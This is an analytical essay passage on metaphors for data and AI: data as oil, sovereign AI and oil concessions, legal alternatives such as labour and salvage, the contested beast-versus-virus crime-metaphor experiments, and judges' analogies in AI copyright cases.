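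China, with 1.4 billion people, produces far more than 10,750 records every second. The researchers went to an American model because they needed worked answers to hard problems, which shopping records don't contain. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Even if China was the Saudi Arabia of data, some of its developers were importing the refined product, much as Nigeria exported crude for decades while importing petrol because its refineries barely worked.

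It is uncertain how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily would leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

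It is also unclear what the United States can do about distillation. The practice is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection of model output could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Cutting off a rival's access to model output is harder than halting oil shipments, because a company that sells answers to the public has to work out which customers are training a rival and can't take back the answers they have already saved.

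### Selling sovereignty

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, uses the oil comparison to tell governments to keep their data. He calls data a "natural resource" that a country should not send abroad for others to "refine" into AI and sell back. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happened with Iran's oil. A British company extracted and refined it, then sold some back to Iranians at prices that a historian quoted in the paper calls exorbitant.

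Huang also says that every country needs sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure or models under its own control. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Nvidia sells the chips for sovereign AI. Humby also had a commercial interest, as he had co-founded a data analysis firm before he told advertisers that data was the new oil.

Yew and colleagues use the history of oil to criticize the companies that sell sovereign AI. They compare sovereign AI to oil concessions, contracts in which Middle Eastern governments gave foreign companies exclusive rights to the oil in a territory. Aramco, then American-owned, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to build a modern nation. Yew and colleagues find the same language of partnership and national leadership in Nvidia's blog posts about sovereign AI.

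They also find a similar dependence on technology. Foreign oil companies trained local workers mostly to operate equipment rather than run the industry, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised their oil. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its guide to building sovereign models relies heavily on its own software, which is open source but requires a paid licence for commercial use, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. A country could own its data and its data centre and still be unable to change suppliers without retraining its engineers and rewriting its software.

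Contracts can also narrow what the two sides argue about. In Iran, the British company answered disputes over labour and profits with formulas for calculating royalties. Negotiators could then argue over the formula instead of who should control the oil. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in the "sovereignty controls" that American cloud companies offer, such as encryption and storage inside Europe. These controls settle where the data is, but the company can still cut off the service, and US law can oblige it to hand data over.

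Yew and colleagues admit that their analogy is imperfect. Oil companies paid governments for access to oil, whereas AI companies charge governments for what they supply. Oil is also found only in certain places, while sellers of sovereign AI say that any country can develop its own. But Yew and colleagues argue that sellers can also extract a resource, because people generate new data whenever they use the system. They therefore want contracts to treat that data as an asset and trace what happens to it. They also suggest measuring how much technology a country actually acquires, much as Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

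Both suggestions are sensible, but the evidence for the danger is weaker than the history makes it seem. Corporate blog posts show how companies sell sovereign AI, not whether the buyers have lost control. The contracts may also differ. Iran's first major oil concession, in 1901, ran for 60 years and covered most of the country, while a government can usually buy computing power from several companies at once. On the other hand, Iran had the wells after it nationalised its oil in 1951, whereas a government that seized a data centre would have chips that go out of date within a few years and would need the same foreign suppliers to replace them.

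The history suggests that keeping data inside a country's borders, as Huang recommends, does not give the country control of it. Canada's rules for sovereign computing providers also cover ownership, but a Canadian-owned provider will probably still fill its data centre with American chips. Unlike oil, data can be shared without being given up, so a small country that keeps its medical scans at home loses the chance to pool them with its neighbours'.

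## Does the choice of metaphor change policy?

People have used the oil comparison to argue both for sharing data and for keeping it within a country, so it can't settle policy on its own. Scholz, a law professor at Florida State University, still thinks it does harm, because it leaves out the people the data describes. Oil formed from organisms that died long ago and have no claim on whoever drills for it, whereas most valuable data comes from living people or is about them. In her view, talking about data as oil puts those people "in the position of long-dead dinosaurs and plants".

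Besides economic differences such as non-rivalry, she points to fungibility, meaning that one unit of a good can stand in for another. A hundred tons of crude is much like any other hundred tons of the same grade, but Medicare records from Tampa can't replace rainfall data from a farm in Iowa. Data can also be traced to whoever produced it, unlike oil in the ground, which nobody made. If a company adds New York's public records to its database, part of that database is something the state collected for its own purposes.

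### A clean title to data

The differences between data and oil matter more in law than in a speech, because a court can enforce a conclusion drawn from a bad analogy. In the United States, a company that owns the land also owns the oil it extracts there. Scholz argues that saying a company "mines" data therefore suggests to Americans that the company owns the data it extracts. But in a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright doesn't protect bare facts, and it is doubtful whether a dataset counts as property at all.

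Anyone who wants companies to have clear title to data must explain why companies need a property right as an incentive when copies cost almost nothing. They must also explain what happens to a database when someone else has a better claim to a few of its entries. The cost of collecting data justifies some protection, but not full ownership.

Oil law is also a poor guide to who should benefit from data and whom to regulate. Most countries treat oil as national wealth because it lies under their territory, and Scholz notes that state-run companies control 90 per cent of the world's supply. But a dataset may describe people in 50 countries and sit on a server in another. Governments can regulate oil through a small number of producers and refiners, whereas almost every company collects data. The rules for selling oil may not suit data either. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code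 covers sales of goods, including oil, but lawyers disagree about whether big data is an asset or a service, and services fall under different rules.

Scholz's objection works best against people who use the comparison to claim ownership of data. It works less well against Hirsch, who compared data breaches to oil spills in order to protect the people whose data is held. Scholz replies that American environmental law is too contested to be a good model, but this is an objection to the politics of that law and doesn't address whether breaches resemble spills.

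Scholz considers three replacements for the oil metaphor. One is intellectual property, which fits data better than oil does because many people can use a song or an invention at once. Some intellectual property is also tied to a person, such as the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. European law already protects databases in a similar way. But intellectual property gives its owner a monopoly, which American law justifies as a reward for creativity, and a company that merely started collecting data early hasn't been creative. Scholz also cites the legal scholar Michael Mattioli, who studied medical databases and argued that intellectual property law encourages individual investment but can hinder the pooling of data.

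Another option is to treat data about people as part of them, like an arm or a leg. Courts already extend the body slightly past the skin, so cutting off someone's shirt can count as battery. On this view, some protections would hold even if a person agreed to give them up, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery. That could help Beth, the platform user who lost her privacy when someone like her sold data, because the law would limit what a company does with information about her, whoever supplied it. But storing one more purchase record isn't an obvious violation the way cutting off a shirt is, which is the same difficulty Hirsch described with the glass house.

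Scholz's last suggested analogy is salvage. Under maritime law, someone who rescues a ship or its cargo earns a reward but doesn't usually become the owner. A company that organises data would likewise deserve payment for its work, but the people who produced the data would keep their claims. Taken literally, though, the analogy fails because the owner of the rescued cargo pays the reward, so Target's customers would owe the company for working out that they were pregnant. Scholz concludes that no single analogy fits and that lawyers should tailor each one to the problem at hand.

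### Sunlight, utilities and labour

Matthijs Maas is similarly wary of all-purpose comparisons in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that metaphors can affect policy at five stages, starting before there is anything to regulate. They influence what engineers build. Some historians of the electric car think that calling it a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model. Metaphors also influence who studies a technology, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew in legal scholars. They can also push an issue onto the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, though campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success.

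Once legislators take up an issue, a metaphor can narrow their options. If they think of AI as a product, product-safety law looks like the natural tool, even though it doesn't address risks that arise during development. In the last stage, judges apply the law, using analogies to decide how existing rules cover something new.

Data as oil is one of three cases that Maas takes from internet policy. He lists it separately from the 55 analogies he collects for AI itself, which include brains, aliens, weapons and electricity. The metaphor emphasises the value of data, the ownership rights of whoever extracts it, and competition between countries. Following Scholz, he adds that the metaphor hides where the data came from. He contrasts it with three other metaphors that favour quite different policies.

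Comparing data to sunlight suggests that data is abundant and that everyone can use it. Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made the comparison at Davos in January 2019, saying that data, like sunshine, keeps regenerating as people use it. Maas associates the metaphor with pooling data for the public good, with some loss of individual privacy. The metaphor also suited Alphabet because nobody can monopolise sunlight, and The Economist had discussed the company alongside Standard Oil less than two years earlier.

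The labour metaphor goes back at least to *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that companies should pay people for the data they supply. In 2018 Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three colleagues developed the idea in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They objected to the view that data is a by-product of consumption, free for companies to collect, and suggested that unions of data workers could bargain over pay. The labour metaphor includes the people whom Scholz says the oil comparison leaves out. But it doesn't guarantee a decent wage, since people who bargain separately could still get almost nothing.

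People who call data a public utility treat it as infrastructure, like water pipes, that needs public investment and institutions to look after it. One such institution is a data trust, whose trustees decide, on behalf of the people the data concerns, who may use it. The metaphor makes it easy to forget to ask whether anyone should have collected the data at all.

Maas thinks a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that every technology allows several. Scholz calls the oil comparison bad logic, but the two are mostly judging different things. Calling data oil to convey that it is valuable is a metaphor, and it does little harm. Inferring that a company owns the data it collects, because an oil company owns its oil, is an analogy, and the inference can fail. Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" almost interchangeably, which makes him sound more tolerant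 of bad inferences than he needs to be.

He offers questions to ask about any metaphor rather than a better metaphor. The questions are which features the metaphor picks out, which other metaphors would fit those features, how well it captures them, what it hides, and what follows for regulation. Suppose a minister says that data is the new oil and that hospital scans must therefore stay in the country. The minister has picked out the scans' value and the risk that foreigners will profit from them. Both are real, but other metaphors fit the same features. If the scans are a product of labour, patients and radiologists should share the profit, and if they are infrastructure, a trust should manage them.

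The oil metaphor captures Huang's worry that a foreign company will sell the refined product back to the hospitals, but it leaves out the patients and the fact that a copy can go abroad while the original stays put. A law written with only oil in mind could require all scans to stay on domestic servers and still let a domestic company do what it liked with them. Such a law would appeal to local data-centre owners, and the government might well put its industry ministry in charge instead of its privacy regulator. The minister may still be right to restrict exports, but the bill needs a section on patients.

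### Beasts and viruses

Choosing metaphors carefully is worthwhile only if they affect what people decide. Scholz and Maas both cite an experiment about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Later in the report, crime was either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The statistics were the same in both versions.

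The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools or a stronger economy. Of the students who had read about a beast, 74 per cent wanted enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read about a virus. Only 3 per cent of students named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the statistics.

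Changing a single word produced a similar gap. In an online experiment, 253 people read a crime report that was identical except that it called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Enforcement was chosen by 71 per cent of those who read "beast" and 54 per cent of those who read "virus". The word had no such effect when people gave a synonym for it before reading a report that didn't contain it. In other versions of the experiment, people chose which aspect of the city's problems to investigate, and the metaphor influenced their choice only when it came at the start of the report rather than the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next.

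In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to reproduce it in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* but couldn't. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and others that removed phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. None of their four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, showed an effect of metaphor.

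The largest experiment had 1,026 participants. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, people averaged 1.05 after reading about crime described as a beast, 1.09 when it was described as a virus, and 1.10 when it was described as a problem. Simply reading about crime did shift people's views toward enforcement. In the first American experiment, which also asked for opinions beforehand, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, and the metaphor made no significant difference to the rise.

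In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that only 350 of the 1,026 participants had read the original text with one of the two metaphors. They also argued that the meaning of one answer option had changed. Both teams had counted the option that combined neighbourhood watch programmes with "community outreach" as enforcement, but people in a new survey rated it closer to reform.

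Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled those 350 people with 526 participants of their own. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54 per cent of the beast group and 61 per cent of the virus group chose enforcement, the opposite of what the theory predicts. If it counts as reform, the figures are 34 and 30 per cent, in the predicted direction. They had survey evidence for reclassifying neighbourhood watch, but the result is fragile because it reverses when that one answer is reclassified.

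A later experiment gives better evidence that the metaphor affects policy choices. It dropped the ambiguous option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Among those who read about crime as a beast, 61 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of those who read about it as a virus. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was larger, at 22 points, although the abstract of the 2011 paper had said that a single metaphor could make more difference than party.

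Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original open question with 115 people and reported replicating the result. But they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. When they handled mixed answers as the original study had, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

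Metaphors probably have a small effect on opinion under some conditions, perhaps four to eight percentage points. Scholz cites the 2011 experiment as showing the power of analogy and doesn't mention the failed replications. Maas is more careful, and points out that even people who read a description of crime as a virus mostly wanted law and order.

Crime may also be a poor guide to AI, because most people already have opinions about crime and few have thought about who should own training data. Recent research doesn't settle whether metaphors matter more for AI. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of mostly 2025 work, describes many studies that collect and classify metaphors. In a January 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues gathered more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative American sample over 12 months. They found that the warmth and competence implied by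 people's metaphors predicted how far they trusted AI and whether they adopted it, even after allowing for demographics. Making Science Public takes this as evidence that metaphors can be used to manipulate trust. But people chose their own metaphors, and someone who already trusts a chatbot may be more likely to call it a friend.

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that researchers define a "frame" in so many ways that they risk crediting it with the wrong effects, and proposes a standard list of 49 frames, which might make future experiments easier to compare. In a 2020 experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, participants read a metaphor that made an AI system sound either more or less competent, then worked with the supposed AI, which a person was secretly operating. They judged it more favourably when the metaphor had led them to expect less. If that holds for policy, people who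 hear that data is the new oil might end up disappointed in data rather than eager to regulate it. A direct test would present the same proposal about data in two versions, one calling data oil and the other calling it labour, and ask people who should own the data.

### From opinion to law

Even if a metaphor reliably changed people's opinions, it might not change the law. Participants in the crime experiments read one paragraph and answered at once, whereas legislators spend months hearing from lobbyists, officials and each other, and the rival metaphors they hear may cancel each other out.

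Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" and the more than fourfold rise in the American incarceration rate that followed. But a government that already wants harsher sentences has a reason to talk about war, so the sequence can't show that the metaphor caused the policy. The evidence that the oil metaphor changed policy is even weaker. Scholz knew of no case or regulation that had used the comparison explicitly. She found "data mining" in 272 cases, 35 regulations and 68 statutes, which shows that the phrase became common but not that it changed any rules.

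Maas has a better example in the US military, which came to describe cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. He says this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The metaphor fits the institution, but attacks on computer networks would have given the military a reason to set up such a command however it described cyberspace.

Courts are a better place to look, because judges publish their reasons. The word "beast" in a news report may or may not sway a reader, but a legal analogy can place something in a category that has consequences under a statute. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, for example, online services generally aren't liable for what their users post. Maas explains that a chatbot that resembles a search engine might share some of that protection, while one that produces its own content might not. In copyright suits over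 image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training images. Critics of that analogy preferred to compare the systems to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and a set of measurements can't infringe copyright nearly as easily as a collage can.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether training a language model on books is like teaching schoolchildren to write. William Alsup made the comparison in a case against Anthropic and ruled that the training was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated books was not. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model, unlike a child, can flood the market with competing books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal for this reason, which gave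 future plaintiffs a stronger argument. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs in its case had produced too little evidence of harm to their market.
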